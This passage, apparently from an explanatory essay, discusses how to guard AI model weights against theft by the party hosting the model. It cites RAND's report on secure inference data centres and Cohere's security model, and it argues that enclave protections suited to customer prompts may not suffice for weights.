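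RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites with one-way data links, fixed software and tightly restricted access. The report says companies could build them now, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because the restrictions rule out most other uses. A bank that wants to run a model in its own server room would need a different defence.

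The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* is more optimistic, arguing that a thief who wanted the weights would have to break the same protections that secure users' queries. Cohere's *Security Model* promises customers that their prompts and answers stay protected even from the operator of the infrastructure. But even if the same protections cover both, a host that breaks them once to read queries gets some conversations and has to keep attacking to get more, while a host that breaks them once to get the weight key has the model permanently. An enclave can therefore be secure enough for a customer's prompts but not for the weights.

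The right defences depend on who hosts the model. A large cloud company guards its buildings, serves many developers and would lose a great deal if it were caught stealing, so patched machines, separate keys and a strict key server offer reasonable protection. If the host is a customer with a motive to steal the model, its own server room and no supervision, none of the defences in the table prevents a theft that has to succeed only once. A developer that ships a model to such a customer should choose one whose theft it could tolerate, such as an older or smaller version.
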